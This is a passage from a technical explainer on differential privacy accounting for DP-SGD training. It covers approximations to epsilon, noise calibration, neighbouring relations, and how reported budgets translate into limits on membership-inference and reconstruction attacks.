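The exact value lies between the last two rows. None of these methods changes the model or the noise, but a tighter bound on ε lets a developer train longer within the same privacy budget. Gopi and colleagues estimate that reducing ε from 2 to 1 allows about four times as many epochs.

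### A rule of thumb, and where it fails

Abadi and colleagues proved that a run is private if σ is at least a constant times q√(T log(1/δ))/ε. Rearranged and without the constant, this is the usual rough scaling:

ε ≈ q·√(T·log(1/δ)) / σ.

The rule correctly predicts that quadrupling the number of steps doubles ε, as in the move from 1.26 to 2.55 above. Under the rule, δ matters little, since going from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ multiplies ε by about 1.4. But the theorem holds only for ε below a constant times q²T, and its 1/σ factor is accurate only when σ is well above 1.

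Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, derived a formula that shows what happens at lower noise. Without the record, the likelihood ratio e^ℓ of a full-batch step has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1. Sampling multiplies its deviations from 1 by q, so one step's loss has a variance of about q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). Over many steps the variances add and, by the central limit theorem, the total loss looks normal. A single Gaussian release also has a normal loss, so the whole run behaves approximately like one release with

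μ ≈ q·√(T·(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

For large σ, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², so the formula agrees with the rule of thumb. For small σ, it is much larger than 1/σ², and the two no longer agree. The table uses q = 0.01 and T = 10,000, so q√T = 1.

| σ | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, from μ | ε from the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 13.8 | 4.8 |
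| 0.5 | 7.3 | 57 | 6.8 |

Halving the noise from σ = 4 to σ = 2 roughly doubles ε, but halving it from σ = 1 to σ = 0.5 multiplies ε by more than nine. To bring μ back to 1.3 at σ = 0.5 and the same sampling rate, the developer would have to cut the run from 10,000 steps to about 320. Below a noise multiplier of about 1, a small reduction in noise therefore greatly weakens the privacy guarantee.

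The same threshold appears when the sampling rate q varies. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) fixes T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶ and computes the smallest σ that meets a given ε at each q. As q decreases from high rates, the required σ falls in proportion until it is slightly below 1. It then falls much more slowly, so shrinking the batch further reduces the required noise very little.

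#### How far the central limit formula can be trusted

The central limit formula is an approximation that tends to understate the privacy loss. Lebeda and colleagues published numerical results for a run with q = 0.001, T = 10,000 and σ = 0.8, for which the formula gives μ = 0.19.

| δ | ε, numerical | ε, central limit formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.96 | 0.81 |
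| 10⁻⁷ | 1.19 | 0.90 |

The shortfall grows from 9% to 24% as δ shrinks, because the privacy budget at a smaller δ depends on values further into the tail of the loss distribution, where the normal approximation is worst. The tail contains the rare steps in which the record was in the batch and the noise did not hide it.

In a setting closer to the earlier table, Bu and colleagues report training a handwritten-digit classifier for 45 epochs, or roughly 10,500 steps, with q of about 0.004 and σ = 0.7. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the central limit formula gives ε = 5.07 and the moments accountant gives 7.10. They present the lower figure as the result of a sharper analysis. Gopi and colleagues later showed that, in a DP-SGD example with σ = 0.8, the moments accountant considerably overstates ε and the central limit formula considerably understates it. This suggests that the true ε for the digit classifier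 also lies between the two figures.

The central limit formula is even less accurate at very low sampling rates. For VaultGemma's settings it gives an ε of about 0.25, while the model's developers report at most 2.0. Each sequence enters only about four batches on average, which is too few for its total privacy loss to be approximately normal. The formula is useful for seeing how the settings interact, but the reported ε should come from an RDP or numerical accountant.

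### Choosing the noise for a target ε

Developers usually start from the budget and need the noise. An accountant works in the other direction, from σ to ε, and no simple exact formula inverts it. But ε always falls as σ rises, so a search by bisection finds the answer:

1. Fix q, T and δ.
2. Find one value of σ that gives too large an ε and another that meets the target.
3. Run the accountant at the midpoint. If the result exceeds the target, the midpoint replaces the lower value, and otherwise it replaces the upper one.
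4. Repeat until the two values are close enough, then use the upper one.

Suppose the target is ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, with sampling rate q = 0.01 and T = 10,000 steps, and ε is computed with the central limit formula instead of an accountant. At σ = 2, ε is 2.1, which is too high, and at σ = 4 it is 0.94, so the required σ lies between them. The midpoint σ = 3 gives 1.3, then 2.5 gives 1.6 and 2.25 gives 1.85. Further halving converges to σ ≈ 2.11, and ten halvings locate σ to within about 0.002. A proper accountant would give a slightly larger σ.

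Libraries run this search for the user. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) used Opacus with Poisson sampling and gave it a target ε, δ = 10⁻⁵, the number of epochs and a clipping norm. Opacus returned the noise and, after training, reported an ε that matched the target up to small numerical differences.

The time needed to search for σ depends on the accountant. *Less Random, More Private* (2026) finds σ to within about 1% for Poisson sampling and for newer sampling schemes. Random allocation assigns each record to one randomly chosen step per epoch. For this scheme, *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) reports that one accountant took 4.9 to 10.9 minutes per search and returned up to 4.07% more noise than necessary. Neither search takes long compared with training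 a network.

*Bringing Differential Private SGD to Practice* (van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives a closed formula for a narrower range of settings. It shows that σ = √(2(ε + ln(1/δ))/ε) suffices when ε is below 0.5, δ is at most 1/N, the number of epochs E is above a minimum, and the run has at least about 2E²/ε steps. The number of steps does not appear in the formula because E is fixed. Spreading the same number of epochs over more steps lowers q in proportion to 1/T, so q√T falls and the extra steps do not require more noise. At ε = 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives σ of about 12.5.

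### The same run under other definitions

The privacy budget an accountant computes is valid only for a specific neighbouring relation and a specific way of drawing batches. The table varies only these two for the same run (σ = 2, q = 0.01, T = 10,000, δ = 10⁻⁵). Fixed-size sampling draws exactly qN examples at random for every batch. All four rows use central limit approximations, so they show relative sizes, not certified budgets.

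| Batches | Neighbouring relation | μ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | add or remove one record | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| Poisson | replace one record | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Fixed size | add or remove one record | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Fixed size | replace one record | 1.7 | 8.3 |

Replacing a record can change the gradient sum by up to twice as much as removing it. Lebeda and colleagues prove that, under Poisson sampling, the worst replacement swaps a gradient of length C for its negative.

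If every batch holds the same number of examples, a record that enters a batch pushes another one out. In the worst case the two gradients point in opposite directions, and the sum changes by 2C instead of C. Lebeda and colleagues show that fixed-size sampling therefore needs exactly twice the noise of Poisson sampling under add-or-remove. When σ is near 1, halving the effective noise weakens the guarantee severely. Their run with σ = 0.8 and q = 0.001 has ε = 0.96 at δ = 10⁻⁶ under Poisson sampling and ε = 15.26 under fixed-size sampling. Shuffled batches, which most training code uses, need a separate analysis.

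Clipping gradients in groups can also double the effect of one record. Some programs average the gradients of a small group of examples, called a microbatch, and clip that average to length C. Removing one example can then move the clipped average by up to 2C, the distance between two opposite vectors of length C. TensorFlow's function therefore doubles the sensitivity under add-or-remove when the user declares microbatches, and it assumes microbatches by default. If a developer reports σ = 1 for such a run, the effective σ is 0.5.

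#### Which pair of datasets is the worst?

Every accountant needs a pair of distributions at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs from any two neighbouring datasets. For one step, removing a record is worse than adding one at every ε ≥ 0, but Lebeda and colleagues found that this does not always hold over several steps. With Laplace noise, an alternative to Gaussian noise, adding a record is worse at some values of ε after only two steps, so composing only the removal case can understate ε. Google's library avoids this error by composing the two cases separately and reporting the larger ε. Lebeda and colleagues searched widely for a similar failure with Gaussian noise, found none, and conjecture that removal is always the worse case there.

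*Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) shows that under replace-one with fixed-size batches, an RDP accountant can give a tighter bound than a numerical one, reversing their usual ranking. A numerical accountant needs one pair that is worst at every ε. No single natural pair is, so the accountant combines two, and the result is more pessimistic than any real run. RDP needs a pair that is worst only at one order α. Bok finds that pair and obtains a tighter bound than the numerical accountants in many settings, particularly long runs. For the last row of the table, his limiting formula gives an ε of at most 7.4 instead of 8.3. Numerical accountants are still tighter in some settings, including many with few steps. Both bounds are valid, so a developer can compute the two and report the smaller.

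### Comparing ε at different values of δ

A training run satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, so its ε can be compared only with another ε at the same δ. Developers tend to base δ on dataset size, so two reports often use different values of δ. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes a realistic mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ that is more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

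If both mechanisms behave like a Gaussian release, the μ-GDP formula gives μ = 1.26 for the first and 1.31 for the second. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the first has an ε of about 5.7, so its larger reported ε comes entirely from its stricter δ.

Guarantees stated at different δ can be compared by converting both to the same δ, if the reports give σ, q, T and the sampling scheme. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting μ instead. Because the central limit formula can overstate privacy, they compute the run's trade-off curve with a numerical accountant and take the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve gives no more privacy than the computed curve at any error rate. For the DP-SGD image classifiers they examined, this single number describes the whole curve almost perfectly. It works less well for mechanisms whose privacy loss is far from normally distributed, such as a single release with Laplace noise.

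### When only the final model is released

All the accounting so far assumes that the attacker sees every noisy gradient. If the developer releases only the final model, the noise in later steps also helps hide a record used early in training. A last-iterate analysis is meant to account for this extra protection. Its bound on ε can level off at a constant as training continues, whereas the bound from composition grows without limit.

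Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, survey the conditions that the published proofs require. The first proof, by Feldman and others in 2018, covers smooth convex losses. A loss is convex if every straight line between two points on its graph lies on or above the graph, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Altschuler and others showed that, for smooth convex losses, the privacy loss need not grow with the number of steps if the program also keeps the parameters inside a bounded region. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, Chourasia and others and Ye and Shokri proved bounds that level off exponentially fast. These conditions suit regularised logistic regression and other simple models, but not deep networks, whose losses are not convex.

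Suppose two training runs differ in one record and their models have drifted slightly apart. With a smooth convex loss and a small enough learning rate, a gradient step on the same data never pushes the models further apart, so fresh noise gradually masks the gap. On a non-convex loss, the step can widen the gap.

More recent proofs drop convexity but keep the bounded region. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) shows that for smooth non-convex losses the privacy loss still levels off if the parameters stay in a region of diameter D. Its simplified RDP bound has two terms, the larger of which is usually

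α(1 + ηL)²D² / (2η²s²(1 − β)),

where η is the learning rate, L the smoothness constant of the loss, s the standard deviation of the noise on the averaged gradient, and β a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst picks. The number of steps does not appear. The term comes from a worst-case argument in which the two runs are as far apart as the region allows, a distance D, and only later noise hides the difference.

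This makes the bound enormous for a real network. It is at least αD²/(2(ηs)²), the RDP of one Gaussian release that hides a shift of D with noise of size ηs. Over T steps, the noise alone moves a model with p parameters by about ηs√(pT), which is 100,000 times ηs for a million parameters and 10,000 steps. Any region wide enough to leave training undisturbed has a D at least that large, so the bound exceeds a billion. The simplified version of the bound also requires a noise multiplier above 8.

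Other proofs apply to different algorithms. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) proves a bound that levels off for training that estimates gradients only from loss values, again over a bounded region. Watkins and Arora add noise to the objective once, before training, then run ordinary gradient descent and release the last model. Their guarantee needs no composition, but it covers only strongly convex generalised linear models, such as regularised logistic regression. For deep networks trained with DP-SGD, composition over all T steps is still the standard way to compute the budget.

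## What does a given ε promise against a real attack?

A privacy budget limits every attacker, including those who use methods nobody has invented yet. At ε = 1 or 2, the limit is strict enough that no attacker can pick out training records with much confidence. At ε = 8, the budget alone rules out almost nothing, but a typical DP-SGD run protects its data far better than the budget guarantees.

### From ε to a success rate

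The inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ limits membership inference. Swapping the two datasets gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR), and the lower one applies. The table applies both to an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the records outside the training set, with δ = 10⁻⁵. For comparison, it includes a Gaussian release with the same ε and δ, using the values of μ that Gomez and colleagues tabulate. Accuracy is the share of correct answers when members and non-members are equally common.

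| ε | Highest TPR, from ε and δ alone | Highest TPR, Gaussian release | Highest accuracy, from ε and δ alone | Highest accuracy, Gaussian release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% (μ = 0.27) | 73% | 55% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.4% (μ = 0.50) | 88% | 60% |
| 4 | 55% | 8.0% (μ = 0.92) | 98% | 68% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 26% (μ = 1.67) | over 99.9% | 80% |

The first inequality stops limiting TPR once ε exceeds ln(1/FPR), which is 2.3 at an FPR of 10%, 4.6 at 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%. At ε = 8 and an FPR of 1%, it permits a TPR of 2,981%. The swapped inequality still limits the attacker at ε = 8, but it requires only that the attacker miss about one member in 3,000.

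### Why one pair of numbers overstates the risk

Some mechanisms leak as much as their ε permits. In randomised response, a person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and lies otherwise. This satisfies ε-differential privacy exactly, yet *SoK* (2026) notes that more than 90% of the answers are true once ε exceeds ln 9, or about 2.2. Someone who knows only a mechanism's ε can't rule out that it leaks this much.

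Every output of randomised response has a privacy loss of exactly ε or −ε, whereas the loss of a DP-SGD run varies continuously and rarely comes near ε. Gomez and colleagues show the effect on an image classifier that De and others trained on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 steps, with σ = 9.4, a sampling rate of about one third and a published budget of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The run's full trade-off curve limits an attacker with a 10% FPR to a TPR of 61%, but the limit calculated from the published (ε, δ) pair alone is 99.95%.

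### Reporting μ instead

Gomez and colleagues think a reported guarantee should be short, rank mechanisms correctly, and lose little information about the mechanisms people use. An (ε, δ) pair fails to rank mechanisms correctly when δ varies, as in the earlier comparison of ε = 8 with ε = 6, and the full privacy profile is too long to quote. They argue that μ-GDP meets all three requirements for DP-SGD. The CIFAR-10 run has μ = 1.57, from which a reader can calculate the highest TPR an attack can achieve at any FPR. At δ = 10⁻⁵, μ = 2 corresponds to an ε of about 10.

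The Gaussian curve they fit never overstates privacy but may be too pessimistic, so they add an optional test of fit. The test measures how far the true curve would have to move down and to the left for the Gaussian curve to be at least as private at every error rate. They call this distance the regret and consider the fit good when it is below 0.01. At that level, μ overstates the attacker's advantage, the largest gap between TPR and FPR, by at most two percentage points. The CIFAR-10 run's regret is about 0.001.

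Gomez and colleagues found that any run with σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps passes the test. Many language-model runs don't meet these conditions, including VaultGemma, which used a σ of 0.614. Such runs may still pass, but their developers have to check.

For some other mechanisms, μ is a poor summary or does not exist. A single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero does not, alone, guarantee any finite μ. A pure ε guarantee does imply a finite μ, but if nothing else is known, that μ overstates the TPR an attack can reach at low FPR. For ε = 2 the formula gives μ = 2.36, which would allow a TPR of 23% at an FPR of 0.1%, while ε = 2 allows only 0.74%. In these cases Gomez and colleagues advise reporting the tightest guarantee available, such as the whole trade-off curve, alongside the usual ε.

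### Choosing the attack risk first

Developers usually pick ε, find the σ that meets it, and then translate ε into a statement about attacks. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, start from the attack:

1. Choose an FPR that counts as dangerous, such as 1%, and the highest acceptable TPR at that rate.
2. Fix q and T, and try a value of σ.
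3. Compute the distribution of the run's privacy loss with the record absent and with it present.
4. Find the threshold that the loss exceeds at the chosen FPR when the record is absent. The chance of exceeding it when the record is present is the attacker's best TPR.
5. Raise or lower σ by bisection until that TPR just meets the target.

Each trial takes about half a second, and the whole search takes about a minute for a run of 10,000 steps.

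Setting the noise directly from a limit on the attack's success, without first choosing ε, cut the required noise by up to half. For GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, this raised accuracy by 18.3 percentage points at the same guaranteed limit.

Two noise levels chosen to meet the same limit on an attacker can give different privacy. Suppose a single Gaussian release must keep an attacker's TPR to at most 50% at an FPR of 10%. Calibrating the noise through ε requires e^ε × 10% ≤ 50%, so ε is 1.6, which takes σ = 2.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Solving for the target directly gives σ = 0.78. The table shows the true limits on an attacker in each case.

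| FPR | Highest TPR at σ = 2.4 | Highest TPR at σ = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 50% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.7% |

Both releases meet the target, but the noisier one gives far more protection than the target requires. Direct calibration gives up that extra protection for accuracy, raising ε from 1.6 to about 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A developer who cares only about the named attack loses nothing, but exposure to a rare and very confident identification is about 15 times greater at an FPR of 0.01%.

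The choice of target therefore matters. Kulynych and colleagues also tried calibrating to the attacker's advantage. In simulations with q = 0.001 and 10,000 steps, this reduced the noise by a factor of up to 3.5, but they warn against it because it can weaken protection at low FPR. They prove that when the advantage is capped at 0.5, some mechanism would give an attacker a true positive rate 30 percentage points higher at 10% FPR than under the usual calibration. The gap is smaller for Gaussian noise.

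A limit on advantage alone would allow a procedure that publishes each record outright with probability 0.5. DP-SGD cannot fail this way, but for mechanisms that can, Kulynych and colleagues recommend returning to (ε, δ) with δ far below 1/n. They leave open which FPR and TPR a developer should choose, and whether the 5% level common in science would satisfy data-protection law.

### Attacks on the content of a record

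Many people worry less about membership than about what an attacker could learn about their data. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) bounds the success of three such attacks with one formula. In re-identification, the attacker finds a description that fits only the target's record. In attribute inference, the attacker works out one missing field, such as a diagnosis. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers the record to within a chosen error. As in the membership test, the attacker knows every other record, but has only a rough idea of the target's.

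Each attack can be turned into a membership test. The attacker makes a guess from the released model, and the test answers "present" if the guess fits the target's record. The test's TPR is the attack's success rate when the record was in the training data. Without the record, the guess fits no more often than the best blind guess, so the test's FPR is at most the blind-guess rate. The attack's success rate therefore cannot exceed the TPR that the trade-off curve allows at an FPR equal to the blind-guess rate. For μ = 1, an attack can raise a 1% blind-guess rate to at most 9.2%, and a 0.01% rate to at most 0.33%.

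This bound is much tighter than older conversions. The state-level data from the 2020 US Census have ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard conversion from ε, an attack on them could beat blind guessing by more than 99 percentage points. An analysis based on Rényi differential privacy lowers that limit to 73 points, and the new bound lowers it to 52. When an attack's worst-case gain against a GPT-2 classifier is capped at 15 points, the new bound permits about 20% less noise than the Rényi analysis, and accuracy rises from 52% to 70%. As before, the improvement is possible because the old bound overstated the worst-case gain.

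The result depends on the assumed success rate of a blind guess, and Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safe by setting that rate unrealistically low. The gain over blind guessing can also mislead when blind guesses are nearly always right. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, the answer "healthy" is right 99.99% of the time, so no attack can improve on it by more than 0.01 percentage points, however little noise there is. A tiny gain therefore doesn't show whether the few people who have the disease are hidden. Like ε itself, the bound covers only the chosen privacy unit.

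Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, extend the analysis to attacks on many people at once and to partial recovery. In the single-target cases they compared, their bound is also tighter than the 2025 one. With δ = 0 it has a simple form. If a blind guess succeeds with probability p, no output of the mechanism can raise the attacker's chance above

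e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

The limit reaches 50% when ε is about ln(1/p), so secrets that are harder to guess can tolerate a larger ε. The table assumes all possible values are equally likely.

| What the attacker wants | Blind guess | Limit at ε = 8 | ε at which the limit reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was present | 1 in 2 | 99.97% | 0 |
| A four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 23% | 9.2 |
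| A nine-digit identity number | 1 in a billion | 0.0003% | 20.7 |
| Every pixel of a 32-by-32 colour image | 1 in 2^24,576 | practically 0 | about 17,000 |

The last row greatly overstates how well real photographs are protected, because their pixels are not random and an attacker would usually be satisfied with a good likeness. Even so, the table shows how an ε in the hundreds could hide an image while giving no protection to an identity number.

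### Can a very large budget protect anything?

The strongest case for very large budgets comes from medical imaging, where datasets are small and noise greatly reduces accuracy. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues trained models on three sets of medical images in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024). They attacked the gradients as a malicious server in federated learning might, by adding a layer that copies the input into its own gradient and setting the batch size to one. Each cell in the table gives the model's score, followed by the theoretical maximum reconstruction rate for an attacker with every advantage.

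| Task and score | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 (32 for radiology) | ε = 10⁹ (10¹² for radiology) | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology scans, correlation with true labels | 65.0%; 0.00% | 68.8%; 0.04% | 70.0%; 13% | 70.8%; 100% | 71.8%; 100% |
| Skin lesions, correlation with true labels | 15.6%; 0.03% | 37.5%; 1.2% | 42.8%; 22% | 52.0%; 100% | 51.7%; 100% |
| Liver tumours, overlap with true outline | 1.0%; 1.7% | 3.0%; 18% | 5.6%; 74% | 29.7%; 100% | 28.4%; 100% |

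The actual attack recovered every image from the models trained without privacy and none from the private ones, even at ε = 10¹². An image counted as recovered if its structural similarity to the original exceeded 80%. The tumour model was useless at ε = 20 but matched ordinary training at ε = 10⁹. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without differential privacy is negligent, since a very large budget barely reduces accuracy and still stops a serious attack. They think membership inference matters little in practice, because an attacker who already has a patient's scan has little left to learn.

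Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, take the opposite view. Differential privacy was attractive because it guaranteed protection in advance, so nobody had to test each release. If ε is so large that the guarantee rules nothing out, any protection comes from the added noise, and only testing can show whether there was enough. They object to developers who call such releases "DP-protected" and skip the tests. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) cites a similar worry from the developers of differential privacy, that a large ε can allow "a form of privacy theatre".

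At ε = 1, no membership attack can exceed 73% accuracy (ignoring δ), so Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez go too far in saying that any ε above zero needs testing afterwards. But their objection holds for the budgets in the last private column of the table, and Ziller and colleagues concede much of it. They had no proof that better attacks would fail, and they warn against using their results to justify arbitrarily high budgets. They do recommend a very large budget over training without differential privacy.

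There is reason to expect better attacks, because Ziller and colleagues' attack makes no attempt to remove the noise. At ε = 10⁹, the noise in their attack on the skin-lesion model was 2% of the clipping norm (σ = 0.02). In the diffusion attack by Schwethelm and colleagues, described earlier, the reconstructions only began to differ from the originals at about 5%. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different images and the same σ hides a large image better than a small one. Still, the 0% in the medical study probably reflects the weakness of the attack as well as the strength of the noise.

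Membership is a harder problem for large budgets. At σ = 0.02, the membership test described earlier practically never fails. Ziller and colleagues are right that an attacker who already has the scan gains no new pixels, but membership can reveal something the scan does not. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez note that if everyone in a dataset has the same disease, learning that a person is in it reveals the diagnosis. They also think membership often does not matter, for instance in a census that includes everyone.

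*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) ran four membership attacks that could only query the finished model. The attacks did about as well as random guessing at every ε from 0.1 to 8, but the paper cautions that attackers who can see inside the model may do better.

In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, de Carvalho Bertoli (2026) attacked models that predict the colour of soybean seeds from the plants' genes. The models came from a 2025 red-teaming event run by NIST, the US standards agency. The attacker could only query each client's model, but one client was secretly helping the attacker. The test at the much larger budget of ε = 200 had 13 members and 103 non-members, and each attack was held to a 1% false positive rate, or at most one false alarm. A simple attack based on the model's loss found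 none of the members, while an attack that combined eight signals found four. Four records are too few for a precise rate, but testing only the loss attack would have missed the leak.

At ε = 10, neither attack identified anyone, but the model was too inaccurate to be of much use. In a simulation of the full federated training, its accuracy on the four colours was 16–47%, compared with about 93% without differential privacy and 80–85% at ε = 200. With datasets this small, a developer may not be able to prevent leakage and still get a useful model.

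Membership attacks also keep improving as ε grows, long after reconstruction attacks have stopped improving. *SoK* reports this for two programs that generate synthetic tables from private ones, where membership inference kept improving up to ε = 1,000. Reconstruction stops improving earlier because it must get many fields right at once, and the synthetic table can reveal only the patterns its generator preserves.

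One way past the dispute is to prove a limit on reconstruction directly, without relying on ε. Bourne and Allison combine their limit on what training reveals about a record, described earlier, with the variety of the data to get a minimum average error for any reconstruction attack. A developer can compute this minimum before training and choose σ to meet a target. On four image datasets, it was above zero for some runs with ε over 10, where the usual guarantee is weak. The proof covers the error averaged over all records that might have been in the data, so an unusual patient's record could be reconstructed more accurately than the average suggests. It doesn't cover membership inference, and no comparable proof exists yet for the noise levels that give budgets like 10⁹.

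## Why can two models with the same ε leak different amounts?

A reported ε is one point on a run's privacy profile. DP-SGD can reach that point with many combinations of noise, sampling rate and number of steps, and the resulting profiles differ everywhere else. The models can also leak different amounts because of the learning rate, which strongly affects how much training data a model can repeat but is not an input to the privacy accounting.

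### One ε, many training runs

If a program releases a single sum with Gaussian noise, only one noise level, σ of about 1.09, gives an ε of 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024) prove in *Beyond the Calibration Point* that the trade-off curves of two such releases never cross, so the noisier one is at least as private against every attacker.

In DP-SGD, σ is one of three numbers that determine the curve. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) computed the noise needed to reach ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶ for three runs, each with 180,000 records and batches of 4,096.

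| Steps T | σ | Average number of batches containing a given record |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.80 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 11 |
| 2,000 | 1.43 | 46 |

The three privacy profiles have the same ε only at the target δ. The longest run has the highest ε at larger δ and the lowest at smaller δ. A short run with little noise usually has a small privacy loss, but occasionally a very large one, when a record was in the batch and the noise did not hide it. A long run with more noise accumulates many small losses, so moderate totals are common and extreme ones are rare. An attacker who can tolerate some false positives therefore gains more from the long run, while one who needs near certainty gains more from the short run.

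### Reconstruction at a fixed ε

Hayes and colleagues measured how much this matters for reconstruction. They use a definition called reconstruction robustness, which assumes the attacker knows every training record except one and has a prior over the missing one. A procedure is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attack can reconstruct that record to within error η with probability above γ.

If κ is the success rate of the best blind guess, an attack's success rate can't exceed the highest TPR of any membership test with an FPR of κ, so that TPR is a valid γ.

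For DP-SGD, Hayes and colleagues estimate γ by simulation:

1. Draw many vectors of pure noise, with one coordinate for each training step.
2. For each vector, compute how many times more likely it would be if the record were in the data.
3. Keep the fraction κ of vectors with the highest ratios.
4. Add up their ratios and divide by the total number of vectors drawn.

With unlimited draws, Kulynych and colleagues note, this estimate converges to their own bound on reconstruction, described earlier.

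Hayes and colleagues tested whether real attacks come close to the bound by giving the attacker ten candidate images, one of which was in the training data. The attacker scores each candidate at every step, much as in the earlier membership test, and guesses the one with the highest total. When q is small, most batches don't contain the target, so the attacker adds up only each candidate's qT highest scores.

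They then fixed ε = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and T = 100 for a classifier of handwritten digits and varied q, adjusting σ to keep ε at 4. The table shows the smallest and largest values of q.

| | q = 0.01 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | about 0.6 | about 11 |
| Average number of batches containing the target | 1 | 99 |
| Blind guess | 10% | 10% |
| Success of the attack | about 15% | about 32% |
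| Upper bound on any attack | about 20% | about 35% |

At q = 0.01, there is a 37% chance that no batch contains the target, in which case the attacker can only guess. At q = 0.99, nearly every noisy gradient contains it, so the attacker can average out much of the noise. Both runs protect the target far better than ε and δ alone guarantee, since those values would allow a success rate of 98%. The μ-GDP formula gives 36% for full batches, close to the simulated bound.

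By the same formula, the two bounds would cross if the target were so hard to guess that a blind guess had less than about one chance in a million. At that point, even the best attack on either run succeeds less than once in 10,000 tries. For most attacks with a realistic chance of success, the run with high q and high σ leaks more.

The attacker's prior knowledge can matter more than the training settings. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) studies linear models and measures the budget by ρ, which equals μ²/2 for a Gaussian release. Reconstruction becomes feasible when ρ is about as large as the number of dimensions in the data. If the attacker knows that the records lie in a subspace of s dimensions, the threshold falls to about s. A budget that protects a varied dataset can therefore fail to protect one whose records follow a known pattern.

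### Measuring the gap between two runs

When two curves cross, neither run is more private in every respect. Kaissis and colleagues therefore measure the most privacy that a developer could lose by choosing one run over the other. Their attacker starts with some belief about whether the record is present, sees the output and guesses as accurately as possible. For each starting belief, they compare the attacker's error rates against the two runs. The largest drop in error from the first run to the second is the Δ-divergence, which Gomez and colleagues later used to test how well a Gaussian curve fits a run.

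Kaissis and colleagues started from a run with q = 0.01, T = 500 and σ = 0.54, then raised q and T and adjusted σ to keep ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The divergence rose to about 0.12, so an attacker's error rate could be 12 percentage points lower at the same reported budget. In the reconstruction experiment at ε = 4, a divergence of 0.12 corresponds to the rise in the bound from 20% to 35%.

Reporting μ instead of ε would not reveal this gap. Gomez and colleagues choose a μ that never overstates privacy, so every run with ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ gets a μ of at least 0.92, including the less leaky run with q = 0.01. That run would fail their test of fit, because its curve is far from Gaussian.

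Kaissis and colleagues also re-examined seven CIFAR-10 runs by De and others, all with ε = 8 and the same sampling rate. Accuracy peaked at σ = 3, but excess vulnerability relative to the σ = 2 run kept rising with σ. Raising σ from 2 to 3 therefore improved accuracy but increased exposure, even though ε stayed at 8. Raising it further reduced both accuracy and protection.

The gap can also be negligible. A run with σ = 3 and 3.4 million steps was at most 0.0008 more vulnerable than one with σ = 2 and 1.4 million steps at the same low sampling rate. The gap was this small because both curves become almost Gaussian over that many steps, and Gaussian curves don't cross.

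### Memorisation in fine-tuned language models

These comparisons assume an attacker who sees every gradient. Hu and colleagues tested whether finished language models with the same ε reveal different amounts to someone who prompts them. They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on about 33,500 Enron emails, and Llama-2 models on TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The target ε ranged from 1 to 16. For each target, they varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and used a privacy accountant to compute σ. They trained each configuration with several random seeds. To exclude models that leaked little because they had learned little, they kept only those that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the pre-trained one.

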